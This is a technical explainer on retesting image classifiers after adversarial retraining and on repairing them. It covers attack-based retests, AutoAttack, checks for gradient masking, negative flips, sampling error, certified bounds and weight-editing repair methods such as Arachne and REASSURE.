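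The reduction in retraining may also have little to do with adversarial images. The best MNIST network used 14,000 of 55,998 images, enough to include all 6,999 adversarial ones. In that case the metric would have removed only ordinary digits, which did not have to be generated. Ranking the original images before attacking them could have reduced the work of generating adversarial ones, but Durán et al. did not test this.

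### The published reviews

PeerJ's *Review History* (2023) contains the three referees' reports. The journal received the manuscript on 20 March 2023 and asked for major revisions on 17 April. The editor singled out the size of the datasets and the retraining step. The journal accepted the revised version on 6 June.

The second referee pointed out that the datasets and networks were simple, and that the conclusions might not carry over to larger ones. This objection is still fair, because although the published article covers five datasets rather than the four in the first submission, its largest network has only nine layers. Durán et al. acknowledge that their results depend on the datasets, architectures and attacks they used, and call for experiments with others.

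The same referee asked why training from scratch did better than continuing from the original weights, and whether the training settings were responsible. Durán et al. kept the original training settings for the retraining, so the published article does not rule this out. For networks retrained on adversarial images alone, the referee also suggested continual learning, a family of methods for learning new data without forgetting the old. Durán et al. list this as future work.

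None of the referees objected to using the test set to choose the best network, or asked for separate accuracy figures on unaltered and altered images. The third referee came closest to raising the problem with the stored inputs, noting that attacks depend on the network they target and that the manuscript did not clearly explain how the adversarial training set was made. This referee was satisfied with the revision, although the article still does not name the target network. Readers can use the code in the public replication package to confirm that all the test inputs came from attacks on the original network.

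## Testing the retrained network again

Stored adversarial inputs are aimed at the old weights, so a retrained network also needs fresh attacks. A full retest has six steps.

| Step | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the stored adversarial inputs | Known failures have not returned | Whether new failures are just as easy to find |
| 2. Repeat the training attack against the new weights | This attack finds fewer failures than before | Whether other attacks find more |
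| 3. Run stronger attacks, and attacks not used in retraining | Measured robust accuracy is closer to the true figure | Whether an untried attack would do better |
| 4. Measure clean accuracy | The average cost on ordinary images is acceptable | Which images changed |
| 5. Count negative flips | The update lost few correct answers | How much each lost answer matters |
| 6. Break the results down by class | No class has lost much more than the others | Small losses in classes with few test images |

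Steps 1 and 4 take seconds, so a team can run them after every pass of training. The attacks in step 3 are slow, so the team can save them for networks that have passed everything else.

### Stored inputs as a regression test

If the stored inputs include images from the repair set, the network may have memorised them. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) warns that passing the same test cases after retraining gives developers "a false sense of robustness". It recommends retesting on inputs that the old network misclassified and that were not used for retraining.

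Testing on held-back inputs removes the memorisation, but those inputs were also made to fool the old weights. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) measured how much this matters in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked a VGG-16 network that classified 92.37% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, added 50,000 adversarial images to the 50,000 original training images, and retrained. They then tested the new network on stored adversarial inputs and attacked it again.

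| Attack | Success rate before retraining | Accuracy on stored inputs after retraining | Success rate of the repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |
| FGSM | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |

GAP trains a second network to produce one fixed pattern that fools the classifier when added to any image. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near an image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes.

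Accuracy on stored inputs is almost the same in all four rows, while the success rate of the repeated attack ranges from 13% to 99%. A tester with only the stored inputs could not have told the four cases apart. Memorisation does not explain the high scores, because for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, Thakur and colleagues describe 10,000 adversarial test images in addition to the 50,000 for training. The network had learned to classify new images made against its old weights correctly. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy on stored DeepFool inputs was 71%, close to the 72.42% on ordinary images, and the repeated attack again succeeded 99% of the time.

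The two 99% figures are hard to interpret because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner enlarge the change until the label flips, so they succeed on almost any network, including a robust one. A more robust network requires a larger change, but the study does not give the size of the change before and after retraining, so it may have increased. FGSM's fall from 92.8% to 44.7% is a fairer comparison because the maximum change was fixed (ε = 0.07), but a single-step attack is weak, and training on its output can produce label leaking. A PGD attack at the same ε would have shown whether retraining made the network more robust.

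Thakur and colleagues nevertheless conclude that retraining can easily defend networks, because attackers seldom have continuous access to the gradients. This is too optimistic, since their evidence on black-box attacks covers only one method and leaves out attacks transferred from a substitute network.

An older paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), also attacked its networks again after retraining, though they classified malware rather than images. Adding 100 adversarial samples and training for one more pass lowered one network's misclassification rate from 73% to 67%. Another network's rate fell from 69% to 68%.

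The retest should still include the stored inputs, because a failure on them can show that an update has undone a repair. The result is easier to interpret alongside a control, which Durán et al. lacked. The control is a copy of the old network retrained for just as long on ordinary images only. If the copy scores 80% and the adversarially retrained network scores 90%, most of the apparent repair came from simply changing the weights rather than from training on adversarial images.

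### Repeating the training attack, then changing it

Step 2 runs the attack used for retraining against the new weights, with the same norm and budget, on test images kept out of the repair set. A network that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to others. In their RobOT study, Wang and colleagues also tested inputs from three testing tools on the networks they had retrained with FGSM and PGD images. On average, accuracy was 19 points lower on DeepXplore inputs than on FGSM and PGD images, 23 points lower on ADAPT inputs and 26 points lower on DLFuzz inputs.

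*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) retrained networks on images from its testing tool, DeepSensor, and then ran a new PGD attack on each retrained network. When it retrained on 500 PGD images, it then attacked with PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, using 1,000 adversarial examples per attack, and reported how much each attack's success rate fell.

### AutoAttack

For step 3, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four.

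1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising.
2. **APGD-DLR** is the same search on a different loss, explained below. The standard version aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB** looks for the closest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and never computes a gradient.

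*LipShiFT* (2025) calls the first two step-size-free variants of PGD. The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The image from the first section had logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, which gives −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67. The label changes when this value rises above zero.

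Because the DLR loss divides by a difference of logits, scaling up the logits doesn't affect it. Suppose a network multiplies all its logits by 100. Its labels stay the same, but the probability of "dog" falls from 11.4% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. DLR is still −0.67, and its gradient is unchanged.

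The four attacks take much longer than one PGD run. An image that survives them all needs roughly 1,900 gradient evaluations and 5,000 queries to the network. If half of 10,000 images are robust and a query takes a third as long as a gradient evaluation, the attacks take about two and a half hours at the 2,000 evaluations per second assumed earlier.

How much AutoAttack lowers the score depends on which attack it replaces. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a single-step method kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues say that their own PGD attack gives accuracies only about one point higher than AutoAttack's. They ran it for 40 steps on the Carlini-Wagner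 loss, which, like DLR, compares logits directly. A team that finds AutoAttack too slow for every round could use an attack like this between rounds and keep AutoAttack for the final decision.

AutoAttack does not always find the most failures. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard replaced its own figures for five CIFAR-10 networks with those from the networks' original papers, because the attacks in those papers had found slightly more failures. The differences were at most 0.06 points, but they can be larger where attacks are less mature. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Over 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, the new attack broke 455 images that the older one missed, but missed 263 that the older one broke. A tester who runs both attacks and counts an image as broken if either succeeds gets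 a lower and more accurate score than with the better attack alone.

### Signs of a masked gradient

If retraining has masked the gradient, measured robust accuracy rises only because the attack has become weaker. Several checks reveal this.

- **An iterated attack does worse than a single step.** PGD can reach any image that FGSM can reach. If accuracy is 60% under PGD and 50% under FGSM, the search has gone wrong.
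- **A larger budget does not lower accuracy.** Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. A long flat stretch in the curve is suspicious for the same reason.
- **A huge budget leaves some images standing.** With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Ten equally common classes then allow at most 10% accuracy. If PGD leaves 30%, it is missing failures that certainly exist.
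- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** This sign gave away the FGSM-trained networks described earlier. Square Attack, or adversarial images made on another network, can reveal it.
- **Random noise finds failures that the gradient misses.** A few hundred random changes within the budget are enough for this check.

These checks need only a few runs of attacks the team already has, but passing them does not prove that the gradient is sound.

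*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of this screening. It compares white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy, and calculates what Wang and colleagues call first-order loss, with a threshold of 0.1. The tool also attacks each network under several norms, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.3 for L∞ and from 0.1 to 2.0 for L2, because a network that resists one kind of change may fail under another. Its experiments cover ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, all already vetted, so they are a weak test of whether the tool catches a bad network.

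### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence. Suppose a team rounds pixel values to a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. The gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. The tester can keep the rounding when computing the label but leave it out when computing the gradient, which gives a usable direction. If the defence adds random noise, the tester can average the gradient over many runs.

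This extra work is necessary because new attacks have broken many published defences. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the defences they chose, even though most of the inventors had tried an adaptive attack on their own defence. Neither group drew a random sample, so these counts are not failure rates for defences in general. In a 2020 survey of the field, Machado and colleagues also wrote that adaptive attackers had already overcome many approaches.

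Standard attacks exposed many of the same weaknesses. Croce and colleagues cite a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications. On the 2020 leaderboard, four published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% kept between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, and two of the four had appeared at major conferences. The drop from the original evaluation was much smaller for networks that were robust. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under their own 20-step attack and 44.04% on the leaderboard. For the single-step training of Wong and colleagues, the figures were 46.06% and 43.21%. The first measurement was useless if accuracy falls by forty points under a better attack, but a fall of two or three points is normal.

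Adversarial retraining alone changes only the network's weights, so AutoAttack is usually adequate for testing the result. RobustBench limits its comparison to networks with useful gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the classifier. It notes that defences outside these limits, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. A team that adds preprocessing, random noise or a detector to its retrained network goes outside these limits and should plan for an adaptive attack.

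### What robust accuracy is attainable

A requirement that no known network can meet could keep a team retraining indefinitely. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) lists the best networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, all of which use MeanSparse, a technique from 2024.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | WideResNet-94-16 |
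| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | Swin-L |

The leaderboard has no models later than 2024, and papers outside it report higher accuracy on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g, a model with about a billion weights, to 71.0% under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255. They report beating the previous record by 11.4 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, from 2025, reports 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, though its abstract doesn't give the budget. ViT-g and Swin-L are transformers, which compare patches of a picture with one another, so their scores are not a suitable target for a team with a small CNN.

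Most networks do far worse than the record. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the L∞ track average 53.44% robust accuracy, and Wong and colleagues' ResNet-18 is ten points lower. The clean accuracy of the 98 networks averages 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The average drop is 8.5 points on ImageNet and 3.5 under the milder L2 budget. Across all 184 comparisons, only two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each. The comparisons are rough, because about half use a related architecture instead of an exact match. Even so, a team that requires high robustness and a drop in clean accuracy of less than one point is asking for something very few networks have achieved.

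Accuracy under attack may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million synthetic images, and their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current chips. People scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had altered roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small and the curves extrapolate a long way, but to meet a requirement of 95% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a classifier would probably have to give answers that people would call wrong.

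### An acceptance test on 10,000 images

Steps 4 to 6 concern ordinary pictures, and clean accuracy alone can hide most of the changes in how the network classifies them. Suppose a classifier sorts road users into ten classes, with 1,000 test images of each. It classified 9,200 images correctly before retraining and 9,000 afterwards. The team required clean accuracy to stay at 90% or above, so the network just passes.

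Comparing the two networks image by image gives a different picture.

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 8,700 | 500 | 9,200 |
| Old network wrong | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The net loss of 200 correct answers consists of 500 negative flips minus 300 repairs, so one in eighteen previously correct answers is now wrong. Some flips would have occurred anyway, since changing the random seed alone caused regressions of about 1.5% in experiments on small datasets, but the 5% here is well above that. The next section covers how far different repair methods reduce this figure.

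The results may look even worse when broken down by class. If 170 of the flips and only 20 of the repairs are pictures of cyclists, accuracy on cyclists has dropped by 15 points, while the other nine classes together have lost only 50 correct answers. This network would have failed a rule such as "no more than 200 negative flips, and no class may lose more than three points".

The team should look at the flipped images before it decides. If half of the 500 are blurred pictures that people also find hard, the damage is smaller than if all 500 were clear. If they are clear pictures of cyclists at night, no gain in robust accuracy is likely to make up for the errors.

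### Sampling error

If a network classifies a share p of n images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% robust accuracy, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way on 1,000 images and about 1 point on 10,000.

Researchers often test on 1,000 images because strong attacks are slow. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, reports the accuracy of four ImageNet networks under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 randomly chosen images. A sample of this size can distinguish 40% accuracy from 60%, but hardly 50% from 52% when the two figures come from different images.

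The margin is smaller when both networks are tested on the same images. In the acceptance test their results differ on 800 images, which gives a margin on the difference of about 1.96 × √800 = 55 images. The clean loss is therefore 200 ± 55 images, or between 1.4 and 2.6 points, which chance does not explain.

These margins cover only the chance variation in which images the team drew. They don't include the error from a weak attack, which always makes the network look more robust than it is, or the variation between networks retrained with different random seeds.

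### Robustness lost between versions

Teams keep updating a classifier after deployment, for example to handle a new camera or add a class. If they train the new version only on ordinary images, nothing in the loss keeps it as robust as the old one, and measuring clean accuracy won't reveal a drop in robustness. They therefore have to repeat steps 2 and 3 after every update, including those unrelated to attacks.

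An average can also conceal lost robustness on particular images. For a small network, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a verification program to find the exact distance from each image to its nearest adversarial input. Adversarial training raised the average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, but for several images the nearest adversarial input was closer than before. Distances estimated with an attack could have hidden such decreases or shown false ones if the attack searched poorly, but an exact method avoids both errors.

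Testers can count these robust negative flips the same way as ordinary ones. Suppose version 1 withstands the attack on 500 of 1,000 test images and version 2 withstands it on 520. Version 2 fails on 60 images that version 1 handled correctly, but handles 80 that version 1 got wrong. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then about 1.96 × √140 = 23 images. The gain of 20 is within that margin, so it may be due to chance, but testers can still inspect the 60 images on which version 2 newly fails.

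### What certified bounds add

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot provide. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the label. If certified accuracy is 35% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 50%, the true robust accuracy lies between the two, and no new attack limited to permitted changes can reduce accuracy below 35%.

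Bound propagation replaces each pixel value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network. For the linear classifier from the first section, with ε = 0.05, the total of 3.0 can fall by at most 784 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.96, so it stays above zero and the picture is certified. With more layers, the intervals become too wide. If two neurons both output x and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and allows anything from −2ε to 2ε. This excess width accumulates from layer to layer. Plain intervals take about as much computation as two ordinary passes, and tighter methods take far more. A large network not trained for certification usually has a certified accuracy near zero, even if attacks rarely succeed.

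Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, no L2 change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25, the certified distances are 0.32 and 0.58. More noise extends the distance but makes the pictures harder to classify.

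The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the product must also classify many noisy copies of each picture. Because p is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Certification typically uses 100,000 copies per image, so 10,000 images require a billion passes, or about 46 hours at 6,000 passes per second. The method suits L2 budgets much better than L∞ ones. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces an L2 change of 1.74, far beyond the distances just calculated.

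Another approach is to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly as its input changes. *LipShiFT* does this with a transformer and tests it with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 36/255 (0.14). RobustBench's L2 budget is about three and a half times as large. For a team that wants to retrain an existing CNN, certification is mainly worthwhile when the attack budget is small and a single failure would be very damaging.

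### When to stop

The loop that Wang and colleagues propose stops when the network meets a robustness requirement on a separate adversarial validation set with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy, or when the testing budget runs out. Their pseudocode checks only the robustness requirement, so a team that copied it would keep retraining a network that cannot meet the requirement, however much clean accuracy it lost. They also suggest that users can adjust the requirement as they go, which is reasonable if the original figure was a guess, but a team that lowers it after seeing the score can make any network pass.

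Four rules, written down before the first retest, cover most cases.

- **Accept** when every condition holds with room for sampling error. If the requirement is 60% robust accuracy, a network should score at least 62.6% on 1,000 images or 60.8% on 10,000 to make a pass by luck less than 5% likely.
- **Reject the latest version** when it exceeds the limit on negative flips or on losses in any class, even if its robust accuracy has risen.
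- **Stop retraining** when two rounds in a row bring a gain smaller than the margin of error. More inputs of the same kind are unlikely to help, and full adversarial training or a larger network may.
- **Give up the method** when the money or time runs out, or when the requirement lies beyond what networks of that size have achieved anywhere.

Wang and colleagues offer another sign of convergence. In their experiments, as networks became more robust, the first-order loss of the adversarial inputs made against them clustered closer to zero. This sign should not be used alone, because a masked gradient also brings the loss close to zero.

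Every round should use validation images, not the final test set. Suppose five versions each have a true robust accuracy of 59% and the requirement is a score of 60% on 1,000 images. Each version has about a one-in-four chance of passing by luck. If the team tests all five on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is 78%. A team whose network fails the final test therefore needs new test images before it tries again.

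## Repairing a network without full retraining

Retraining takes suitable images, computing time and some tolerance for negative flips. A team may lack one of these because a supplier delivered the network without its training data, a dangerous error must be corrected within hours, or customers insist that every correct answer stay correct. The team can instead edit a small share of the weights or add a patch, a small extra network that corrects the old network's output.

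Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, object that retraining lowers the average loss instead of targeting particular errors. They designed their tool, Arachne, to patch a network until its owners can retrain it properly. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, likewise treat repair as a complement to full retraining, which aims to raise overall accuracy and needs enough time and data.

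### Arachne: searching for new weights

Arachne needs some misclassified images and some correctly classified ones. It works in two phases, locating suspect weights (steps 1 to 4) and then searching for better values:

1. Consider only the weights that feed the network's final layer.
2. For each weight, compute the gradient of the loss on the misclassified images, and keep the weights with the largest gradients.
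3. For each remaining weight, compute its forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from.
4. Keep the weights on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other weight beats on one measure while at least matching them on the other.
5. Search for new values for these weights, and put the best set into the network.

Suppose four weights have gradients of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and forward impacts of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Arachne keeps three of them and drops the weight that scores 0.4 on both measures, because another scores 0.5 on both. *NeuRecover* (2022), a paper on a later repair tool, explains that Arachne considers only the final layer to limit the number of weights it has to optimise.

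The search uses particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a complete set of candidate values, which Arachne first draws at random from a distribution fitted to the layer's existing weights. In every round, each particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards its own best position so far and partly towards the swarm's best. A later version of Arachne instead uses differential evolution, which makes new candidates by combining old ones.

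Arachne ranks the candidates by a fitness score:

fitness = (repaired + 1) / (loss on failures + 1) + (intact + 1) / (loss on correct images + 1)

"Repaired" is the number of failures the candidate corrects, and "intact" is the number of correct images it leaves correct. Including the losses gives a candidate credit for progress that has not yet changed a predicted label.

The mix of failures and correct images strongly affects which candidate Arachne ranks higher. Suppose there are ten failures and 100 correct images. Candidate A repairs six failures and keeps 97 images correct, with losses of 1.0 on the failures and 0.1 on the correct images, and scores 3.5 + 89.1 = 92.6. Candidate B repairs only two failures but keeps all 100 images correct, with losses of 2.0 and 0.05, and scores 1.0 + 96.2 = 97.2. Arachne therefore ranks B, the more cautious repair, higher. With far fewer correct images,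 A could score higher.

Sohn and colleagues report that the repair tool Arachne reduced a CIFAR-10 network's most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5%, with no additional training data. It performs much worse on vision transformers, for which it was not designed. In tests by Ishimoto and colleagues, it repaired 17.1% of the targeted errors on average when applied to the transformer's feed-forward layers. Their own tool, RepTran, also scores the neurons in those layers and repaired 74.7%. Each of their 18 test sets contained only 8 to 42 targeted errors, so the result from any one set is imprecise.

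### When no correct answer may be lost

Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu tried to repair a network without causing any negative flips in the class under repair. They used 10,186 car images in seven classes and a simplified form of NeuRecover, which looks for weights that affect failures but not correct answers. They ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times.

Repairs avoided negative flips for errors on pictures grouped by front or back view, but not for errors on pictures of partly hidden cars. The hidden parts varied in size and position, which probably made those errors harder to fix in isolation. Requiring no negative flips on either training or test data left very few repairs, sometimes one or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

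Adding more correctly classified images to the search did not help. The fitness score multiplies the share of these images that stay correct by a weight, which was 6 in one experiment. With 500 such images, each one that became misclassified lowered the score by 6/500 = 0.012. With 1,000, each lowered it by only 0.006, and more of them became misclassified. A team that adds correctly classified images under such a formula should raise the weight in proportion.

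No setting can guarantee that predictions will not flip on images the team does not have. Nakagawa and colleagues still see value in protecting the known images, since customers may want assurance about at least those.

### REASSURE: a patch for one linear region

REASSURE, which Fu and Li introduced in 2022, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a patch that acts only near the failure. It uses the linear regions of a ReLU network, which are areas of the input space where no ReLU switches on or off.

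The repair of one misclassified image proceeds as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and note which ReLUs are on. Each ReLU gives one inequality, and together the inequalities mark out the linear region.
2. Find a linear correction, p(x) = Cx + d, that produces the correct label everywhere in that region. A linear programme, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints, picks the correction whose largest value in the region is smallest.
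3. Build a support network, g(x), that outputs 1 inside the region and 0 outside, apart from a thin band at the edge.
4. Use g to switch the correction on and off, and add the result to the old output.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, give the formula for such a support network. They use patches for the opposite purpose, making a network forget an image by forcing a wrong label on it, but the construction is the same. If the region has N inequalities of the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, then

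g(x) = ReLU(Σᵢ n(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) − N + 1), where n(t) = ReLU(λt + 1) − ReLU(λt)

The function n equals 1 when its inequality holds and falls to 0 over a distance of 1/λ once it fails. If all N inequalities hold, g is ReLU(N − N + 1) = 1. If any inequality fails by at least 1/λ, the input to the ReLU is at most 0, so g is 0. For a single pixel with a region from 0.2 to 0.4 and λ = 100, g is 1 at 0.3, 0.5 at 0.405 and 0 at 0.42.

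For each output, the patch is then

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as any value that p can take in either direction. Inside the region, the K terms cancel and h equals p. Outside it, both ReLUs output zero, so the old answer stands.

This protects strongly against negative flips, because nothing changes outside the region and its edge. Inside the region, however, every input gets the same label, so the patch would mislabel any image of another class there. The method also depends on the architecture. In their comparison of fixing methods, You and colleagues could apply REASSURE only to networks with at least three consecutive fully connected layers. In a CNN, such a patch can act on the features that the convolutional layers produce, as it does in PRUNE, so the region consists of feature values instead of pixels.

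### Provable repair with a linear programme

Provable repair changes a network's weights to guarantee that it produces specified outputs on a specified list of images. It is simplest in the final layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of features. Changing only this layer's weights leaves each image's features fixed, so the logits change linearly with the weights, and a linear programme can find the smallest change that gives the required outputs.

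Suppose an image has two features, with values 2 and 1, and the logit of its correct class is 0.6 below that of a wrong class. The team wants it to be at least 0.1 above. Adding a and b to the correct class's two weights raises its logit by 2a + b, so the requirement is 2a + b ≥ 0.7. The smallest change, measured as |a| + |b|, is a = 0.35 and b = 0.

Suppose the network also correctly classifies an image of the other class, with features 2 and 0, by a lead of 0.5. Raising a by 0.35 would add 0.7 to the competing logit and turn this image into a negative flip. To keep a lead of at least 0.1 on this image, the team adds the constraint 2a ≤ 0.4, and the solution becomes a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. If two images had identical features but different labels, there would be no solution, and the solver would report this.

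PRoViT, a repair method for vision transformers, uses a linear programme to repair the final layer. PRDNN, which Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2021, can also repair earlier layers. It uses the old weights to determine which ReLUs are on and the new weights to compute the values, so the output stays linear in the changes to any one layer.

The guarantee can cover a whole region as well as single points. A linear function reaches its extremes at the corners of a region, so constraining the corners of each linear piece is enough. But Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An L∞ budget around one MNIST digit forms a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, even before the network's linear pieces divide it. For images, these methods can therefore guarantee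 a list of points but hardly ever a full perturbation budget.

### Other failures nearby and elsewhere

A repair that corrects one adversarial input can leave a worse one nearby. The linear classifier from the first section had 784 weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and gave a picture of a seven a total of 3.0. Suppose an attack with ε = 0.1 moves 700 pixels in the harmful direction and 84 in the opposite direction. The total falls by (700 − 84) × 0.005 = 3.08, to −0.08, and the label becomes "three".

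The team could repair this by adding 0.1 to every total. The altered picture would then score 0.02 and be classified as a "seven" again. But moving all 784 pixels in the harmful direction would still lower the total by 3.92, to −0.82. Every picture of a three that used to score between −0.1 and 0 would also become a negative flip, because it would now be classified as a "seven".

Correcting inputs one point at a time is also hopeless because there are too many to correct. Before the repair, an attacker could flip the label with any full-size change that moved at least 693 pixels in the harmful direction. There are more than 10¹²⁰ such combinations, and each point repair would remove only one.

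A REASSURE patch covers a linear region instead of a single point, but that region may not contain every perturbed image the budget allows. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its adversarial version typically crossed many linear regions. Patching only the region that contains the adversarial image leaves the others unchanged, and an attacker can look for a failure in one of them.

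A repair that covers every permitted change to an image is guaranteed to protect only that image. If a team proves that no permitted change can alter the label of 1,000 photographs of stop signs, the proof still does not cover the next photograph the car takes, because it differs from all 1,000 by more than the permitted amount. Robust accuracy on new images rises only if the repair generalises, which the team has to measure by running fresh attacks on such images.

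### Sixteen methods on five datasets

You and colleagues compared 16 ways to fix a network under the same conditions. From 36 published methods, they kept those that were recent and that they could obtain or reproduce:

- Six whole-model methods retrain or fine-tune: Apricot, Editable Training, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair.
- Two layer-level methods change or extend particular layers: 3M-DNN and REASSURE.
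- Eight neuron-level methods locate suspect neurons or weights and adjust them: Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR, DISTRREP, GenMuNN, VERE and INNER.

The five datasets ranged from MNIST, with a small CNN that was 97.90% accurate, to ImageNet, with a 249-layer network that was 71.70% accurate. The others were CIFAR-10, its variant CIFAR10S, in which some pictures lack colour, and UTKFace, a set of faces. Methods that needed extra images took them from a separate repair set, and You and colleagues used validation images to choose the best repaired network and a test set to measure it. They ran every method three times.

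Of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, 63 produced a usable network. In the other 17, the method did not suit the network, failed to run or lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The averages below cover only the usable cases.

| Level of repair | Mean repair rate | Mean relative change in accuracy | Mean negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
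| Layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

The repair rate is the share of the old network's errors that the new one corrects. The published formula divides by all test images, but the reported figures cannot have been calculated that way, because one method repaired over 70% on MNIST, where the old network misclassified only 2.1% of the images. The negative flip rate is a share of all test images, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

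The averages can be compared as image counts by applying them to the CIFAR-10 test set, where the network misclassified 689 of 5,000 images. A typical whole-model method would repair about 102 of these and cause 97 negative flips, a net gain of about five images. A neuron-level method would repair 50 and cause 86, and a layer-level method would repair 41 and cause 47, so both would leave the network with more errors than before.

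Methods repaired more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases, ten of which involved whole-model methods. GenMuNN caused almost no flips but repaired nothing on four of the five datasets. In one case, Editable Training repaired 36.49% of the errors but caused flips on 12.45% of the test images.

Repair also became harder as networks grew. Arachne's repair rate was 12.70% on MNIST, 5.42% on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it fixed about 24 of roughly 7,075 errors and introduced about 28 new ones, a negative flip rate of 0.11%.

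Editing weights did not always save time. On CIFAR-10, 3M-DNN took 49 seconds, Arachne took 19 minutes, and Apricot, which trains many additional networks, took 227 hours. FSGMix, a fine-tuning method, took 13 minutes on the same dataset. On ImageNet, it took less than a fifth of the 144 hours that I-REPAIR, a neuron-level method, needed. A team that has its data but little time should therefore try light fine-tuning before ruling out retraining.

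### Robustness as a side effect

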